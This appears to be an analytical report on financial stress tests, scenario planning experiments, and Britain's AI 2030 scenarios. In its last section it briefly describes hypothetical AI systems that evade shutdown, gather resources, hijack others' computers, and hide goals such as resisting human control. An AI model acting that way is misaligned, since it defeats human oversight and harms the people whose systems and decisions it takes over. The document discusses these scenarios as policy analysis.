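The Federal Reserve had never put SVB through its stress test. It tested the largest banks every year, but a 2018 law relaxed the requirements for banks of SVB's size. SVB's executives had lobbied for the law, according to *Feds Key Bank Test Overlooked Interest-Rate Risk for a Decade*. The Federal Reserve's 2019 rules then put many banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets on a two-year cycle. SVB's first test was due in 2024. The Federal Reserve found that it would have been in 2020 under the old rules.

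An earlier test would probably have missed the problem. The severely adverse scenarios for 2022 and 2023 both described a deep recession in which short-term interest rates were close to zero. Long-term rates also fell, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. In addition, accounting rules did not require SVB to deduct from its capital the losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity. By the end of 2022 these losses had reached about $15 billion, more than its $13.7 billion of common equity. The pre-2019 rules would have required SVB to deduct losses on the smaller group of bonds it was prepared to sell, but this would have lowered its capital ratio only from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the minimum.

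Liquidity rules, which require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of withdrawals, might have done better. Bloomberg's *Feds Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) quotes a banking trade group's finding that SVB would have passed a liquidity test with "flying colors". The Federal Reserve later calculated, from data SVB had filed, that the bank would have met the reduced requirement for banks of its type. But in February 2023 it would have been about $14 billion short of the full requirement, which applied to such banks before 2019.

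Some of SVB's own tests showed that it was in trouble. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, found that the bank repeatedly failed its internal liquidity stress tests from July 2022. Managers arranged more funding too slowly and switched to less cautious test assumptions. In April 2022, when a model showed that the bank had exceeded its own limit for interest-rate risk, they had similarly changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. Meanwhile, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose.

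The review blamed SVB's board and managers first. It also concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses, had failed to make it fix those they did find, and were working under weaker rules and a less assertive policy after 2018. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, to address weaknesses in the bank's oversight and risk management, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it. The central bank was reviewing its own work, but its inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) also found that examiners should have looked much more closely at the risk from rising rates. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports a view that ordinary supervision was more likely than the special rules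 for large banks to catch these problems. The evidence mostly supports that view, although the older rules would also have made SVB run its own stress tests with scenarios suited to its business.

### Publishing the test in advance

SVB was an extreme case of a problem that also affects tested banks. When a single scenario sets the capital requirement, managers have a strong reason to prepare for it and less reason to prepare for others. Gandel (2012) argued in *Where the stress tests failed* that banks had spent years protecting themselves against the risks in the test, while the largest losses come from what nobody expects, such as the fall in house prices after 2005. British planners had a similar problem with influenza, although they had no financial incentive to do well in the scenario.

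Using several scenarios would make it harder for banks to prepare for only one, as the blog bankregblog argued in 2023. The blog noted that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had asked before SVB failed whether the stress test covered a wide enough range of risks. In 2024 the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios, including one with high inflation and rising rates. These scenarios don't affect capital requirements, so banks have less reason to game them but also less reason to act on the results.

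Banks have a different complaint, that they can't see how the test works. The GAO said in 2016 that limited transparency could undermine public confidence in the results, and found that the Federal Reserve had not analysed its severe scenarios enough (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). Trade groups sued over the test's secrecy in December 2024. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years so that its capital requirement would vary less. In October it proposed publishing its models in full and inviting comments every year on the scenarios and on major model changes. In February 2026 it adopted that year's scenarios but voted to keep the banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models.

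The banks' argument is reasonable because the test affects billions of dollars of capital, which the Financial Services Forum calls an expensive form of funding, and outsiders can't find mistakes in a model they haven't seen. In the worked example, a $2 billion difference in estimated losses decided whether the bank passed.

Barr, who voted against the October proposals, thinks full disclosure would make the test weaker. The Federal Reserve itself argued in 2017 that banks could use the details to improve their results without reducing their risks. Suppose the Fed's model predicts losses of 10 percent on one kind of property loan and 6 percent on a nearly identical kind. A bank that knew this could switch to the second kind and hold less capital, although its loans would be just as likely to fail. If many banks switched, they would all be exposed to the same error in the model. Requiring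 regulators to invite comments on each major change could also slow their response to new risks.

Disclosing the models is easier to defend than disclosing the scenarios early. The October proposal would test banks' balance sheets from the end of September, which would stop banks from rearranging their loans after seeing that year's scenario. But banks can still guess next year's scenario if each one usually resembles the last. Regulators could publish the models and a large set of possible scenarios, then choose a few at random after the balance-sheet date. Banks would have to prepare for the whole set, much as the Colorado River's planners had to consider thousands of futures.

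### Plans for a bank's own failure

A stress test is meant to make failure less likely. Large banks must also write a resolution plan, often called a living will, a crisis plan for their own failure. It lists the services that customers and other banks can't do without, such as payments, and the parts of the company that provide them. It also explains how those parts would get cash while the authorities sell, shrink or recapitalise the bank. The largest American banks usually plan to put only the parent company into bankruptcy, so that its shareholders and bondholders take the losses and the subsidiaries that hold deposits stay open.

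SVB filed its first failure plan for the bank on 1 December 2022, 14 weeks before it failed, using figures from the end of 2021. During 2022 it never tested whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and when the run came it had not set up the collateral and procedures it needed to borrow there. According to the review, better arrangements probably wouldn't have saved SVB but could have made its failure more orderly. The government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, including the uninsured ones.

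Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had a much more developed plan. After years of scandals and losses, its customers withdrew more than 110 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022, and the run resumed in March 2023. The Swiss authorities had prepared to write off the bank's shares and convert tens of billions of francs of its bonds into new shares. This would have given the bank new capital without a buyer. Instead, on 19 March, they announced that UBS would buy it for about 3 billion francs, with government guarantees and emergency loans from the central bank. They also wiped out about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds.

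The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, reviewed the case in October 2023. It found that the authorities could have carried out the resolution plan but judged a sale more likely to calm the markets. American banks had failed only days earlier, and no country had used such a plan on a bank of this importance. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that it was no time for experiments. The Board also noted legal difficulties with converting bonds held by American investors, and said countries needed a reliable public source of cash for a bank in resolution. Switzerland had to create part of its own source by emergency decree in the week of the sale.

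The plan was also better suited to a bank that had run out of capital. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, but its customers no longer trusted it, and turning bonds into shares might not have persuaded them to leave their money there on Monday morning. The plan still gave the authorities a fallback if UBS refused to buy Credit Suisse. If UBS fails, no other Swiss bank will be large enough to buy it, so the authorities may have to use a resolution plan.

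## Experiments on whether scenarios and role-play improve judgement

Case studies can't settle whether these methods work, because nobody knows what Shell would have done without its scenarios or how Britain would have responded to Covid-19 without Exercise Cygnus. Experiments can compare people who used a method with people who didn't, but there are few of them and they test different claims.

Suppose the managers of the port hold a scenario workshop before they decide on a sea wall. A supporter might claim that the workshop gave them accurate foresight, so that they expected something close to what later happened, or, more modestly, that it improved their judgement, for example by making them less sure of a shaky estimate. The supporter might also claim that the managers made a better decision with the information they had, or that the port got better results, such as less flood damage.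 Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others, because managers can become suitably unsure about the sea and still build the wrong wall, and a freak storm can ruin a port that planned well.

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), by Robert Lempert and three RAND colleagues, reviewed 52 studies and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios. Lempert helped to develop Robust Decision Making, so the reviewers were unlikely to be hostile to scenarios.

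### Confidence and framing

Most people are overconfident when they estimate quantities. When they give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the right answer, the range often misses it. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast figures such as profit margins and market shares, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

The experiment had no control group, so some students may have widened their ranges only because they were answering a second time. Wider ranges are also better only if the old ones were too narrow, as when a student's 90 percent ranges contain the answer half the time. A student whose ranges contain it 98 percent of the time should narrow them. Finding out which students had improved would require comparing their ranges with the eventual figures.

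Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996. Psychology undergraduates in their study forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

Schoemaker thought that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. A good story makes an unusual outcome feel more likely than it is, which might offset people's habit of ignoring unusual outcomes. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) report that they could not reproduce his findings in a similar experiment, and they doubt that scenarios work this way.

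Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested whether scenario planning reduces the framing bias, in which people choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. For example, a manager may approve a plan that "keeps 90 percent of customers" but reject one that "loses 10 percent". They randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did.

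The result on framing is more convincing than the one on decision quality, because the students rated their own decisions, and people who have worked through an elaborate process may well think better of the outcome. Derbyshire and colleagues also doubt that students working on a simplified case can stand in for executives.

### Transport experts and their investments

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied experts instead of students. They ran three workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. The participants included owners of freight companies, executives and government planners.

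Each expert first judged the proposed investments alone. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, making sure each scenario had a similar mix of professions. Each group discussed its scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone heard the results from all the scenarios. The experts answered the same questions before the workshop, after working on their own scenario, and after seeing all of them.

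Experts at a state transport department had changed 189 of their 343 judgements by the end, and those at an ocean port had changed 198 of 285. But overall the experts did not become more or less confident. At the port, their average confidence went from 81.1 percent to 81.4 percent.

Seeing just one scenario also changed many judgements at the port. When a group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgements moved in the investment's favour. When the group had voted it wasteful, 69 percent moved against it. This result is partly circular, since the same experts cast the votes. The changes were also not obviously improvements, because each expert had seen only one randomly chosen scenario, which nobody had said was likely. A group that reads a single scenario may favour whatever suits that scenario.

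Experts who had been certain at the start changed 37 percent of their judgements, compared with 71 percent for the whole group. Some of these experts had already chosen the top of the scale, so they could only become less favourable or less confident.

The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible strategies. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four approaches, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting aside money without naming any. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent, and the share favouring the second most flexible approach rose from 12 to 23 percent.

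This fits the idea behind the port's staged wall, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated 351 answers from only 27 people as independent. The agencies needed everyone's advice, so no control group spent the day discussing the same investments without scenarios. Flexibility can also cost money, so a preference for it is not always an improvement.

### Changing a strategy that has stopped working

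Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business simulation in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. This is a drawback because successful organisations are often the ones that find it hardest to change, as NASA's Johnson Space Center did.

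The simulation had the advantage of measuring what people did instead of how they felt about it. But since every player needed to switch strategies, any exercise that made players restless might have helped. A harder test would include games in which the old strategy keeps working, to check whether scenario users abandon it too readily.

Companies can also write scenarios without changing any decisions. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of the public reports that 24 large Australian companies made on their climate scenarios. Only some of the companies showed concrete changes to their investments, business models or risk management.

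### How detail inflates probabilities

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. In an example of the conjunction fallacy, the second group gave higher estimates, although relations are suspended in every future where both events happen.

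An invasion explains the break in relations, which makes the story easier to believe. But adding an event can never make a story more likely, because the probability of two events is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. In the port's earlier scenario, an ice shelf collapses, insurers withdraw, the government spends its money elsewhere and the port has to pay for its own defences. If each step has a 60 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, though a reader who finds each step fairly convincing may well think it is more likely than not.

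In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how countries such as Canada and Japan might develop. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent, and their forecasts were no more accurate.

Experts who were "foxes", drawing on many ideas, were more prone to this than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. CXO Advisory's summary of the book calls this the danger of open-mindedness. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes changed their beliefs after surprising events by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19 percent.

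Suppose the port's managers think there is a 70 percent chance that the port will still be open in 2080 and a 30 percent chance that it will have closed. In a workshop they imagine closure through flooding, bankruptcy and the loss of its shipping routes, and they give these 20, 20 and 15 percent. They still give survival 70 percent, so the total is 125 percent. If a facilitator divides every figure by 1.25 to bring the total back to 100, the probability of closure rises from 30 to 44 percent, even though the managers have learned nothing new about the port. The increase may be justified if they had overlooked bankruptcy before, but a vivid description would also have raised the figure.

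### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

A much larger experiment suggests that scenario thinking can improve forecasts if people also learn to avoid these mistakes. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) tested several kinds of training in a competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to groups that differed in their training and in how much their members worked together.

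Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and to use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Each course took about 45 minutes.

The volunteers then gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 90 percent chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.5.

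| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training was better than no training, and probability training was better still. The researchers kept only the probability training for the second year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in avoiding biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments.

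This is good evidence about accuracy, but the questions were open for only 102 days on average. They also came with a list of possible answers, whereas a planner looking decades ahead has to think of the possibilities first.

Even without probabilities, researchers can check whether a set of scenarios included what happened. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) did this with a program that generates scenarios from rules about how countries behave. Starting from conditions on 1 January 2021, the program produced scenarios with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs among six countries. Three of those five pairs were at war by the start of 2026, and no other pair was.

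Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time. But the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had begun, and anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have done better than random. Publishing the scenarios before the events would make a stronger test. In the shipping example, the program's scenarios included the diversion of ships from the Red Sea but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

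Human planners also miss surprises. The European Environment Agency cites a comparison of 22 scenario studies, in which only half included a sudden break with existing trends and none of the studies based on computer models did.

### Role-play as a way of forecasting conflicts

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested role-play, which they call simulated interaction, as a forecasting method. They gave people short descriptions of the parties to a real conflict and had them act it out until they reached a decision. The researchers used that decision as a forecast of what the real parties had done.

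A 2011 paper compared role-playing a conflict with only thinking through each party's position. The nine conflicts included a dispute over water between neighbouring countries and a protest by artists, and the descriptions disguised some of the parties. Participants chose from a list of possible decisions.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Students thinking about the roles | 33% |
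| Naval postgraduate students thinking about the roles | 31% |
| Students acting out the roles together | 60% |

The naval students, whom the researchers counted as experts, did no better than the novices. Acting out the conflict roughly doubled accuracy, probably because each person had to respond to moves by someone with different aims. One person can't easily work out a long exchange of offers and threats in her head.

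These results come from only nine conflicts, however, and the researchers who selected them were also promoting the method. Even hundreds of forecasts about those nine can't show how well the method would work on other kinds of conflict. The researchers also knew how each conflict had turned out, so they could include the right answer in the list of options.

Simulated interaction differs from an exercise like Cygnus, in which the players were mostly on the same side and responded to events that the organisers had written in advance. Forecasting with role-play requires people to play the opposing parties, several separate groups to play the same situation, and a count of how often each outcome occurs. A single run produces only one forecast. A crisis exercise can still reveal that two officials disagree about who is in charge, whether or not it predicts the crisis correctly.

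### Foresight and company profits

In 2018 René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum published a study of whether companies with better foresight later did better financially. In 2008 they assessed roughly 80 large companies, comparing the strength of each company's foresight practices with the level its business environment seemed to require. When they looked at results in 2015, the companies whose practices had matched their needs had 33 percent higher profitability than the average and 200 percent higher growth in market value.

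Measuring foresight seven years before the results improved on earlier work. A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may simply be more likely to use scenarios.

The later study reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a company that was well run in 2008 may have had both good foresight practices and good profits in 2015. Suppose there are 100 companies, half of them well run. The well-run companies earn a 12 percent return and the others earn 6 percent, whether or not they practise foresight. If 40 of the well-run companies and 10 of the others practise foresight, the average return is (40 × 12 + 10 × 6) ÷ 50 = 10.8 percent among companies with foresight and (10 × 12 + 40 × 6) ÷ 50 = 7.2 percent among those without it. The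 companies with foresight earn 50 percent more only because more of them are well run.

Researchers can adjust for differences between companies that they have measured, such as size and industry, but management quality is hard to measure. Random assignment would deal with this, but Derbyshire and colleagues explain that it is difficult inside one company because managers in the two groups would talk to each other. A government could more easily assign scenario training at random among a few dozen local emergency partnerships, then compare their plans a year later using scores from judges who didn't know which partnerships had been trained.

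### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Scenario planners usually refuse to say how likely their scenarios are. Their strongest argument is that probabilities require a complete list of what could happen. Derbyshire and colleagues distinguish between "small-world" uncertainty, where such a list exists, and "large-world" uncertainty, where people change their behaviour and new things appear. A forecaster in 1990 could have estimated newspaper sales in 2010, but could hardly have estimated the effect of social networks, which did not yet exist.

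Planners also worry that managers will ignore outcomes given a low probability. If Wack's team had given an oil shock a 20 percent chance in 1972, Shell's managers might have planned as if it wouldn't happen. People who would dispute any probability given to a one-metre rise in sea level may still agree that a plan would fail if it happened.

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. If the port's managers build no wall, they are acting as if the chance of a high rise is below about 11 percent, the point at which the staged wall becomes the better choice. Stating their figure would let others challenge it. Calling a scenario "plausible" hides disagreement, because one reader may take the word to mean 5 percent and another 40 percent. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible, which a reader of four scenarios could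 easily take to mean 25 percent each.

Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes, because their forecasts can be scored. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes a project that collected over a million forecasts of more than 500 events. A planner who offers four scenarios without probabilities gets little of this feedback, because events can hardly ever prove the planner wrong.

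Most of this evidence concerns the near future. *Long range subjective probability*, which uses data that Tetlock collected for his book, is an exception. It scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear weapons, some of which nobody could fully check until 2022. The study's designers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Artificial intelligence and oil markets change much faster.

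The forecasters have the better evidence for questions that have a known set of answers and will be settled within about a year. For the 2080s, the planners are right to distrust precise probabilities, but the weakness of long-range forecasts does not show that scenarios work better. Part of the dispute is also misdirected, because a detailed story has a tiny probability whether or not it is useful. A probability makes more sense for a broad outcome, such as a rise of more than a metre, or for an event with a date.

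### Using scenarios and forecasts together

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners first write scenarios, so that they consider futures they would otherwise miss. They then turn each scenario into questions about events in the next year or two that would make it more or less likely, and forecasters give probabilities for those events.

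Suppose that Unum, the insurer that used scenarios about AI and jobs, gives a 25 percent chance to futures in which AI mainly replaces workers. Its planners choose a signpost, such as British unemployment passing 7 percent by the end of 2028. They think this has a 70 percent chance in those futures and a 20 percent chance in the others. The overall chance of passing the signpost is then 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 32.5 percent. If forecasters put it at only 10 percent, they and the planners have a disagreement worth discussing. If unemployment does pass 7 percent, the probability that AI is mainly replacing workers rises, by Bayes' theorem, to 0.175 ÷ 0.325, or about 54 percent.

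The result depends heavily on the 70 and 20 percent estimates, which are also judgements. If a recession could easily push unemployment above 7 percent without AI, the 20 percent should be higher and Unum would learn less from the signpost. Several signposts are better than one, provided that the same recession wouldn't trigger them all.

Planners can also ask how likely a future would have to be to change their decision, as Evan Bloom did for the Colorado River. Han Smit and Thras Moraitis combine scenarios with calculations of the value of waiting or committing early. Their examples, which Chermack and colleagues describe, include an airport that expands in stages as demand becomes clearer.

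These combinations are sensible but need testing. A tournament like the one Mellers and colleagues ran could randomly assign teams to use scenarios, forecasts or both, and score the strategies they choose as well as their predictions. Teams that use both should write their scenarios before estimating any probabilities, and then check that the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to 100 percent.

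## The British government's AI scenarios for 2030

The British government encourages every department to use a shared set of AI scenarios, and it assigns the scenarios no probabilities. The Government Office for Science wrote the first set in 2023 and replaced it in June 2026. Unum's planners had crossed two uncertainties, but the government's team combined five and later six, using a method called morphological analysis. In this method, planners list the possible outcomes of each uncertainty, check the outcomes in pairs, and reject every combination that contains a contradictory pair. They then choose their scenarios from the remaining combinations.

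### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Officials wrote the first set of scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

With help from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI would be, who would control access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes for 2030. Access, for example, could stay with a few large companies or open up to small firms and developers who publish their models.

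Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties, looking for pairs that could not plausibly occur together. For example, the experts might decide that unsafe AI can't go with heavy use, because people avoid products they don't trust. The other three uncertainties can still vary in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so rejecting that pair removes 8 combinations. If the experts also decide that open access rules out close global cooperation, that second pair appears in 8 combinations too, but 2 of them are already gone, so 18 remain.

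These two rejections are invented. The team's actual checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

The team could have read through all 32 combinations, but checking pairs saves much more work on larger problems. Six uncertainties with five levels each, as in the 2026 edition, give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs. However, one wrong judgement about a pair can remove many futures at once. In the most dangerous of the 2026 scenarios, AI is very insecure, but organisations use it heavily because they are in a race and the leading system hides its goals. A team that had rejected the first pair in the example would never have considered that future.

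### The 2023 scenarios compared with events

For each scenario, the team also described turning points that might lead to it in 2025. The table compares one development from each scenario with what had happened by mid-2026, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

| 2023 scenario | What it included | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states start selling cheap, capable AI abroad in 2025 | The Chinese firm DeepSeek released a cheaply trained system in January 2025, and China became the leader in open-weight models |
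| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of chips in 2025, and open-source developers learn to manage with fewer | Cheaper open models arrived, while conflict over chips remained a risk |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new architecture in 2025 ends doubts about further progress | Progress continued, but largely because developers trained models to reason before answering |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Developers turn to narrow systems for particular industries | The leading systems became more general and more autonomous |
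| AI Disappoints | AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030 | Leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time |

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. The 12-hour figure comes from METR, a research group that measures how long a task would take a skilled person. The Government Office for Science warns that the figure covers software tasks and doesn't show that AI can work as independently on other tasks.

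The first set of scenarios was most accurate on international politics. All five had middling or poor global cooperation. The United States later shifted its priority from safety to growth, and both it and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit. But a few matches are weak evidence of foresight, as with Shell's many scenarios.

The scenarios' main failure was setting the lower bound for AI progress too low. In 2023 the team's lowest plausible outcome for capability in 2030 was a system limited to "call and response", with a person overseeing it. AI agents had gone well beyond that by early 2026. Half of the original 32 combinations used that outcome, so they were out of date four years before 2030. The high end may also have been too cautious about timing. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents don't hijack other people's data and computers to reach their goals until the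 late 2020s, but a related incident happened in July 2026, as a later section describes.

### The 2026 edition

The Government Office for Science revised the scenarios with the technology department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. The new edition has six uncertainties because the team separated job losses from the adoption of AI, which a company can use heavily without replacing its staff.

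Each uncertainty now has a five-point scale from the lowest to the highest plausible outcome for 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. A high score can be bad, since a 5 for labour displacement means AI replaces many workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
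| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough judgements. The report's main account gives Slow Burn a 3 for access, but an annex gives it a 2.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI share prices fall, and organisations give AI little autonomy. Progress is just as slow in Open Frontier, but open-weight models nearly catch up with the best private ones, which helps start-ups, criminals and hostile states. In this scenario, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Loss of control can therefore happen without very rapid progress.

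In the next two scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and allied countries agree on safety standards. People still supervise most tasks, partly because computing power is scarce. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad.

In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, including resisting human control. Because the United States and China are in an arms race, officials dismiss warnings and give the system control of critical infrastructure.

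The scenarios leave out some worrying combinations. The 2023 set included a future in which extremely capable AI was open to everyone and terrorists were using it to develop biological weapons. The team merged that scenario into Take-Off, where an American public-private partnership controls access to the best systems. In the current set, open models match the frontier only when progress is slow. Open models in Transformation Economy are about 18 months behind the leaders and still help attackers. Even so, a department worried about biological weapons should probably add the missing scenario itself.

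High capability with low adoption is also missing. The team concedes that this could happen if laws, culture or limited access held organisations back.

### How departments can use the scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In stress testing, they ask how a policy would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change now. In the third exercise, they add a shock, such as the failure of safety tests that everyone had relied on.

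Suppose officials stress-test a law that requires developers to let the AI Security Institute examine their most capable models before release. The law could work well in Slow Burn, where examiners have time to keep up, and in Augmented Growth, where allies have similar standards. It would do worse in Open Frontier, because many of the models are Chinese and users can remove the safeguards after the examination. In Transformation Economy, there are only two companies to examine, but both are American and Britain can't easily do without them. In Take-Off, the leading system may behave well only because it is hiding its goals.

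The officials might keep the law but seek an agreement with Washington on access to American models, which would help in the last two scenarios. They would also need a way to monitor models after release, and tests that don't rely on a model behaving honestly.

According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used the scenarios. Its one detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which extended three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, further into the future. Its staff then compared the effects on areas such as patients, the workforce and equity. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and used the answers to refine the scenarios.

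The health department treated highly capable AI as a given, arguing that the real question was how the health system would deploy and benefit from it. This saved effort but removed both scenarios in which AI progress was slow. A hospital plan that relies on AI to replace scarce staff could work in all three remaining scenarios and still fail if progress slows. The case study describes how officials adapted the scenarios but names no policy that they changed as a result, so it is evidence that the scenarios were used, but not that they improved decisions.

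### Leaving out likelihoods

The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its report, arguing that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. The scenarios also overlap, since the real future could contain parts of several or move from one to another. Percentages for the five scenarios therefore wouldn't have to add up to 100 and would be hard to interpret.

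But departments still have to decide how much to spend on each danger. The team also judges likelihood in words. It expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030, which makes Open Frontier less likely. In 2023 it listed an AI that rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence among its "wildcards", developments it considered possible but not likely. By 2026 much of that idea had moved into Take-Off, one of the five main scenarios. The team presumably now thinks this outcome is more likely, but it doesn't say by how much.

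The team could compromise by forecasting only the speed of progress and leaving the stories without probabilities. It already sorts its scenarios into three non-overlapping trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Even a rough range would help with some decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent £5 billion of damage, but only if progress takes off. On expected value, it is worth buying if the chance of a take-off is above 2 percent (£100 million ÷ £5 billion). A range of 5 to 30 percent would therefore be precise enough for this decision.

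### Leaving out British policy

Both editions also leave out any new action by the British government. If a scenario already included a licensing system for AI, officials couldn't use it to find out what would happen without one. Leaving out new policies lets departments test different ideas against the same starting point.

Leaving out government action makes the scenarios less realistic. The Government Office for Science called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing". In the Transformation Economy scenario, mass protests and recession-level unemployment would put ministers under enormous pressure to act, and their actions could change how fast companies adopted AI. The omission matters less for the speed of AI progress, over which Britain has little influence.

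The rule is also hard to follow. In Augmented Growth, the allies that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. An official who used this scenario to test whether Britain should seek such standards would find that Britain had already helped to create them.

British pandemic planners left a similar gap before 2020. Departments could avoid repeating it by testing their plans twice, first against the published scenarios and then against versions that include ministers' probable reactions. The second test would show whether a hurried ban or an emergency tax undermined the plan.

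### Other scenarios for the same period

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down. They concern the technology's progress, so they resemble Britain's three trajectories more than its five full scenarios. A government using them would have to add its own assumptions about jobs, security and politics. The British team cites the OECD paper, so any agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

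*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. CFG places them on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced AI is, but says the positions are approximate. It chose the scenarios for their diversity as well as their plausibility, much as the British experts did when they voted.

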